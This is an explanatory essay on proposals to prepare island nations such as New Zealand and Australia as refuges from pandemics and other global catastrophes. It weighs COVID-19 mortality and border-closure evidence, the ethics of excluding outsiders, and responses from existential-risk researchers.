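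Boyd's other suggestion in the interview was that governments agree in advance on certain places to serve as refuge islands. He thought they would accept this because it was in humanity's long-term interest. Leaders might well sign such an agreement before a pandemic, but keeping to it while their own people were dying would be much harder. The agreement would also publicize the refuges' locations. Boyd dislikes the word "lifeboat" for these islands because, at least in a pandemic, he doesn't want other people running to them.

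Cooperation with Australia looks more achievable. New Zealand and Australia already have close trade and defence links, and Australia could supply some of what New Zealand lacks, including fuel, minerals, medicines and manufactured goods. In their 2025 article, Boyd and Wilson also proposed cooperating on vaccine production. In a comment on the summary of the 2022 study, Boyd wrote that the world should prepare at least two islands, in different hemispheres, in case one failed.

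In the interview he also suggested pairing Tasmania with the South Island, which would be harder to carry out. Tasmania is an Australian state, and New Zealand's government and about three quarters of its people are on the North Island. Isolating the two islands could mean that two national governments shut out most of their own citizens.

In a 2021 paper, Boyd and Wilson proposed changing the Sendai framework, the United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk that governments adopted in 2015. New wording could mandate preventive measures against global catastrophic and existential threats. They also wanted political leaders to discuss island refuges at international summits. In 2025 they argued that disaster planning still focuses on familiar, mostly local hazards and neglects engineered pandemics, nuclear war and failures of advanced AI. The Sendai framework is voluntary, so new wording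 would not by itself make any government prepare.

### The people outside

Boyd compared a refuge nation to a household of "preppers", people who store supplies for a disaster. He told North & South that letting others in would be counterproductive because newcomers could carry the infection or make food scarce. The food argument is weak for Australia and New Zealand, the two leading candidates. By the 2022 study's own estimate, Australia could feed another 85 million people even in the most severe nuclear winter, and New Zealand another four million or so.

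Infection is a much better reason to keep people out, but quarantine could let a refuge accept at least a few. Boyd said he and his colleagues had not foreseen managed isolation, the system New Zealand later used to quarantine arriving travellers, because they were planning for complete closure. Their plan would have excluded New Zealanders overseas as well as foreigners, and they acknowledged in their 2017 study that refusing to let citizens return was ethically difficult. Admitting anyone is still risky, because one mistake in quarantine could kill everyone on the island. For a utilitarian such as Boyd, that risk could justify turning everyone away, despite the objection that letting people die is always wrong.

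The government would also have to decide whether to send home the foreigners already in the country. The 2017 study put the cost of their flights at NZ$1,000 each, but in a pandemic that threatened everyone, those sent home would probably die. On the study's figures, housing some 151,000 visitors at NZ$200 a day would cost about NZ$5.5 billion over 26 weeks. That is less than a twentieth of the benefit from a successful closure in Scenario B, so a government could afford to let them stay.

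Boyd answered the "white-saviour criticism" by pointing out that the leading islands happen to be well suited. He also proposed work visas that would bring hundreds of people from every nation to live in the refuge country in rotation, so that many languages and cultures would survive. When the interviewer said this sounded like a zoo, Boyd replied that, unlike zoo animals, these people would benefit.

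The scheme is small enough to be practical, since two hundred people from each of about 190 countries would come to 38,000, less than 1% of New Zealand's population. But countries are a poor stand-in for cultures. Many have dozens or hundreds of languages, and a few hundred temporary workers might not be enough to preserve even one of them. The workers' families might also be outside New Zealand when the border closed. The scheme would preserve some diversity but would give other nations no say in how the refuge was run or how its people rebuilt the world.

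### The people inside

Boyd and Wilson's 2019 paper left open how the people of the chosen islands would feel about serving as a refuge. They have reason to welcome it, since most preparations would also protect them in smaller emergencies. But they would have to pay for reserves they might never use, and possibly accept a stronger military. In a catastrophe, they might have to support a border closure that kept out their own relatives.

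Jehn and colleagues suggested citizens' assemblies, panels of ordinary people who deliberate on a policy, as a fair way to settle trade-offs in preparing for catastrophes. An assembly could decide, for example, whether to admit citizens from abroad and how much risk to accept in doing so. Its members would need to know what their government expected and had planned for. In 2022, Boyd and Wilson complained that New Zealand's National Risk Register was classified and that they could not tell what plans existed for extreme trade isolation.

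## Did COVID-19 support the idea, and how did existential risk researchers respond?

COVID-19 began to spread a few months after the first paper appeared, and in 2021 Boyd and Wilson used it as an early test of their proposal. They found that islands had "performed relatively well" and took this as support for their three leading candidates. But their data ended in September 2020, before mass vaccination and the Delta and Omicron variants.

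Baum and Adams later compiled COVID-19 case and death figures up to 18 January 2022 for the ten islands that the 2021 paper rated highest. They listed official counts alongside University of Washington estimates, which are meant to include unreported cases and deaths.

| Place | Official deaths per 100,000 people | Estimated deaths per 100,000 people | Estimated infections per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
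| New Zealand | 1.08 | 1.47 | 0.6 |
| Australia | 10.58 | 10.84 | 58 |
| Iceland | 12.08 | 18.30 | 73 |
| Japan | 14.58 | 56.10 | 11 |
| Sri Lanka | 71.07 | 84.28 | 26 |
| Cuba | 73.64 | 110.40 | 45 |
| Jamaica | 85.44 | 155.21 | 79 |
| Malta | 98.34 | 119.34 | 47 |
| Bahamas | 182.84 | 272.85 | 108 |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 228.44 | 339.85 | 65 |
| United States, for comparison | 254.90 | 298.51 | 99 |
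| China, for comparison | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1.4 |

The top three lost few people, but the other seven had very mixed results. Trinidad and Tobago's death rate was close to the American rate on the official count and higher on the estimate. In *Pandemic and postpandemic islandness*, Kelman (2021) argues that islands' supposed lack of connections has never ruled out epidemics and that isolation is a matter of degree, which is a reason not to expect uniform results. Many islands depend on tourism, a connection that Baum and Adams describe as a significant cause of the virus's spread.

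Death counts can also make a country look like a better refuge than it is, because a vaccinated country with good hospitals can have many infections and few deaths. By January 2022, New Zealand was the only one of the top three still keeping the virus out. Most of Australia had relaxed its borders the month before. Iceland had relied more on very extensive testing than on exclusion, according to a 2025 briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre. If a pathogen that killed half of those it infected had spread as widely in Iceland as COVID-19 did, about a third of Icelanders would have died. They would surely have taken stricter precautions against such a disease, but Iceland's low death toll is not evidence that it could have kept one out.

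### Two refuges that are not island nations

Baum and Adams define a pandemic refuge as a place that provides safety or avoids significant harm, whatever its geography. By that definition, two of the most successful refuges were China (0.39 official deaths per 100,000 people) and the state of Western Australia (0.34). Both did better than all ten islands. Outside observers suspected China of under-reporting its deaths, but Baum and Adams judged that this did not change the overall finding.

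China had almost every disadvantage that Boyd and Wilson's entry rules are meant to avoid. The pandemic started there, and the country has the world's longest land border, 22,457 kilometres shared with 14 neighbours. After two people carried the virus across the border from Myanmar, officials tested more than 280,000 local residents. The government quarantined arrivals, locked down whole regions and destroyed infected animals. Critics called the policy "draconian", but for two years it prevented outbreaks and ended those that occurred.

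Baum and Adams also pointed out that a catastrophe that left China largely unharmed would almost certainly not end civilization. China's success seriously challenges the rule on land borders, though the Myanmar case also supports that rule. China needed a reliable test and an enormous effort to contain two infected people, and it might not have had a test for a new engineered pathogen that spreads for weeks without symptoms.

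Western Australia is a weaker counterexample. It covers the western third of the continent and, as Baum and Adams acknowledged, works much like an island, and it belongs to the country that Boyd and Wilson ranked first. But it does show that a government need not isolate a whole nation. In January 2022 the state had recorded 49 cases per 100,000 people, compared with about 8,000 in New South Wales. Tasmania, a real island, had 40 times Western Australia's rate because it had already reopened.

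Western Australia's economy made the policy easier to sustain. Mining provides 47% of the state's output, and companies can ship iron ore out without bringing many people in. Western Australia was the only Australian state whose economy grew in 2019–20. Baum and Adams also credited the state's strong quarantine tradition and its residents' history of wanting to secede, which may have made them more willing to shut out other Australians.

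Both places were open refuges, because they traded throughout the pandemic. Baum found this encouraging, and said in the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) that such refuges could give people outside a high degree of economic support. A closed refuge would be safer from infection but couldn't help outsiders or import what it lacked. In a worse pandemic, a refuge might be unable to stay open. Baum and Adams warned that exports could spread a more infectious pathogen, and that foreign demand could vanish if other economies collapsed.

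### Omicron and deadlier pathogens

Omicron spread so easily that both refuges soon struggled to contain it. Cases in Western Australia began to rise after it slightly relaxed its border in February 2022, and it ended its refuge policy on 2 March. Baum and Adams still counted Western Australia as a success because it had vaccinated most of its people by then. China tried to maintain its controls, but Hong Kong suffered a deadly surge, and a lockdown in Shanghai was strict enough to cause food shortages. In a postscript in April 2022, Baum and Adams wrote that refuges might not be viable against anything as infectious as Omicron unless they were completely closed. China gave up most of its controls that December.

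The problem is partly arithmetic. Suppose that n infected people slip past quarantine in a year, and that each has a chance s of starting an outbreak that officials can't stop. The refuge then stays safe for the year with probability

(1 − s)ⁿ.

With five such people, the refuge has a 59% chance if s is 10% and a 3% chance if s is 50%. A more infectious pathogen raises s, and probably n as well.

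A deadlier pathogen could raise or lower the odds. Confirmed COVID-19 cases had a fatality rate of 1.9% when Baum and Adams wrote, compared with 11% in the 2003 SARS outbreak and estimates of 14% to 60% for H5N1 bird flu. People who fear a disease more will put up with stricter controls for longer, which should lower n. During COVID-19, that motivation faded as vaccines made the disease less dangerous. But if a deadly pathogen got in, it could kill or disable the people who run the quarantine, power stations and hospitals.

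Baum and Adams thought that refuges would remain viable unless the pathogen were significantly more infectious than the virus that causes COVID-19. Their postscript suggests that Omicron had already come close to that limit. COVID-19 tested only part of Boyd and Wilson's proposal. Disruption to supply chains was fairly minor, so no refuge had to survive without imports or rebuild anything.

### The 2025 study of 193 jurisdictions

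*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 sovereign jurisdictions, 48 of them islands. Wilson was one of the four authors. They used excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 combined, which is the number of deaths above or below what earlier years would predict. This measure does not depend on COVID-19 deaths being reported. They also adjusted for age, since older populations were at greater risk.

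The researchers identified five places that had explicitly aimed to keep the disease out or end its spread: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Average excess mortality there was −2.1 per 100,000 people, slightly fewer deaths than normal, compared with 166.5 elsewhere. Islands averaged 64.8 and non-islands 194.3. Some earlier studies had also counted Iceland, Japan and South Korea as elimination countries. Boyd and colleagues left them out, but this doesn't seem to have exaggerated the strategy's success, because Iceland and Japan also had negative excess mortality.

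The researchers measured border closure by counting the days each government spent at the strictest level of an Oxford University index, a ban on arrivals from all regions. The index does not cover returning citizens. Among the 39 islands that reached this level, those that stayed at it longer had clearly lower excess mortality, with a correlation of −0.62. Among 120 non-islands, the correlation was only −0.13. A model of 36 islands that used only the length of closure and GDP per person accounted for 58% of the variation in excess mortality. In that model, 100 more days of closure is associated with a fall from 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people to about 66.

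Places that never fully closed complicate this result:

| Days at the strictest level | Islands: excess deaths per 100,000 | Non-islands: excess deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 (9 islands) | 98.0 (24 places) |
| Fewer than the median | 102.8 (20 islands) | 203.9 (60 places) |
| More than the median | 42.3 (19 islands) | 220.6 (60 places) |

Among both islands and non-islands, places that never imposed a full ban did best on average. Many rich countries never imposed one, including more than half of those in Western Europe. China and Singapore pursued elimination without a full ban, relying on quarantine and other controls. Of the seven places with negative excess mortality, six were islands (Antigua and Barbuda, Barbados, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand and Taiwan) and the other was landlocked Mongolia. Iceland never really closed to tourists from the European Union.

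The study also did not find that countries that closed sooner had fewer deaths, although speed is central to Boyd and Wilson's plans. This may be because it counted days from 1 January 2020 instead of from each country's first case. New Zealand and Taiwan closed at almost the same time, but New Zealand did so 20 days after its first case and Taiwan 58 days after.

New Zealand's success also depended on more than keeping the virus out. Genetic evidence shows that the virus entered several times before the border closed, and quarantine failed repeatedly afterwards. The country used lockdowns, testing and contact tracing to end each outbreak until Delta arrived in 2021.

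### Did border closures save the lives?

*The great divide*, a briefing on the results of Boyd, Baker and colleagues (2025), calls the pandemic a "natural experiment". That is too generous, because governments chose their own policies, and the ones that chose elimination were often rich and well run. When the researchers took account of government corruption in the 19 islands with data, the estimated effect of each day of border closure fell by half and was no longer statistically significant. Islands with less corruption tended to have lower mortality. Honest, capable governments may have saved lives by running their borders better or in other ways, and 19 islands are too few to separate the two explanations.

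Low mortality could also have led to long closures, since a government with no outbreak has a strong reason to keep its border shut, while one whose people are already infected has little to gain. The mortality estimates may also account for part of the pattern. The six Pacific states in the Oceania region with the longest closures all have an excess mortality of 0.0, which looks more like an assumption in the underlying model than six separate measurements. The researchers also lacked usable data on trust in government for most islands, and did not adjust for vaccination or chronic illness.

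Other research on border closures is divided. Boyd and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Shiraef and others that found no evidence in favour of closing international borders, and a 2023 analysis of 166 countries that found total closure temporarily slowed transmission.

Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border restrictions and growth in GDP per person, and concluded that strict restrictions "may not significantly harm economies". But among the richest third of countries, GDP per person fell by 0.9% from 2019 to 2020 in those with long closures and grew by 1.2% in those with short ones. In Oceania the pattern was reversed, with growth of 2.6% in countries with long closures and a decline of 1.1% in those with short ones.

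The researchers also calculated growth from five-year averages, which hide sudden losses. A country whose output fell 10% short in one year would appear to have lost only about 2%. The result is therefore weak evidence that closure does little economic harm, and it provides almost no evidence about a pandemic that stops trade.

The study ends in 2021, so it leaves out the deaths after protected countries reopened. The Public Health Communication Centre's briefing, which Wilson co-wrote, partly fills that gap by covering six rich island nations to the end of 2023. New Zealand had 20 excess deaths per 100,000 people over the four years, the fewest of the six, and the United Kingdom had 390, the most. The United Kingdom did not bring in intense border controls until June 2020, three months after New Zealand, Australia and Iceland.

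New Zealand delayed the virus long enough to vaccinate people before it spread widely. This partly addresses the worry, raised by the quarantines of 1918, that a delay only postpones deaths. But New Zealand imported the vaccine, which a refuge could not do if the countries that make vaccines had collapsed.

### Few direct replies

Baum and Adams wrote the most substantial of the few direct responses to the two pandemic papers. Jehn and colleagues, including Boyd, later accepted the point about China and Western Australia. The EA Forum serves effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most cost-effective ways of doing good. Its *Refuges* entry lists the first paper as further reading, but describes refuges as "structures", also known as bunkers or shelters, which hardly fits a nation.

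Most of the praise on the forum was for Boyd and Wilson's 2022 study of nuclear winter. One reader called it "groundbreaking", and another found it timely because they were deciding whether to take a job in New Zealand. The most useful question came from a reader who asked how much ash might fall on the refuges, since several of the favoured islands are volcanic or lie near large volcanoes. Boyd agreed that the damage to farms and infrastructure could be severe, which was one of his reasons for wanting at least two prepared islands.

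The same concern came up in the comments on *Help us make civilizational refuges happen*, a call for volunteers by the forum user Linch and two colleagues. A commenter working on the island research suggested building bunkers on at least two islands and studying how bunkers and island refuges could complement each other. The bunkers would give an island a last defence if a disease got past its border.

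In another forum comment, Boyd argued that many, perhaps most, of the ways AI could lead to extinction are through other catastrophes, such as pandemics or war. He therefore recommended building resilience to those catastrophes in case efforts to make AI safe fail.

### The workshop on biodefence shelters

In August 2022 about 25 people met near Oxford for the SHELTER weekend, a workshop on protecting humanity from pandemics worse than COVID-19. Much of the discussion bears on Boyd and Wilson's proposal, though the workshop was about refuges in general and was not a response to their work.

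Korhonen (2022), in *Sheltering humanity against x-risk*, reported that shelters that could save even a small group from otherwise total extinction were probably infeasible. Like Beckstead, he doubted that a few survivors could rebuild, and he concluded that "the best shelter is a functional society", which favours a working nation over a bunker. One of the two strategies with the most support was to help relatively isolated communities resist biological threats. Korhonen added that outsiders must get those communities' consent and be guided by what they want.

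In *Biodefense Shelters*, a participant who writes as Vaniver later called the weekend a "successful failure", because the group investigated shelters, found that they had low value and mostly stopped spending money on them. Vaniver's main argument, which echoed Beckstead's point about accidental refuges, was that several refuges already exist and most of the benefit comes from having the first. Between 50 and 400 people live on North Sentinel Island and violently resist outside contact. A ship reaches the Pitcairn Islands about once a year, so even if a pandemic went unnoticed for six months, the islanders would have roughly a 50% chance of hearing about it before the next ship came.

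This objection is stronger against building bunkers than against preparing Australia or New Zealand, because Vaniver also thought that isolated hunter-gatherers might wait a very long time before resettling the world, and that survivors with modern knowledge could save centuries or even millennia.

The weekend also showed how few people want to live in isolation. When Vaniver asked who would move into a shelter or send their family to one, nobody raised a hand. The one idea Vaniver liked was a self-sufficient island farm, staffed under strict quarantine by young people doing national service. It made no progress after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, as FTX's charitable fund had been the main potential backer of such projects.

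Some later work considers much smaller refuges. *A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* describes an inflatable shelter with an airlock, meant to protect people from mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual biological molecules. Mirror bacteria might evade immune systems and spread through soil, water and animals, so closing a border to people would be much less effective against them than against a virus that people carry.

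### Amusement in the Caribbean

In January 2020 the British tabloid The Sun presented the first paper as a guide to the safest places in a pandemic. Global Voices found that Caribbean readers were mostly amused, partly by the accompanying map, which showed Madagascar twice, once off the coast of Brazil. Some readers thought it sensible to favour countries with their own food and energy. Others enjoyed the irony that people from the rich North might one day be desperate to reach the Caribbean, and at least one wanted to keep them out.
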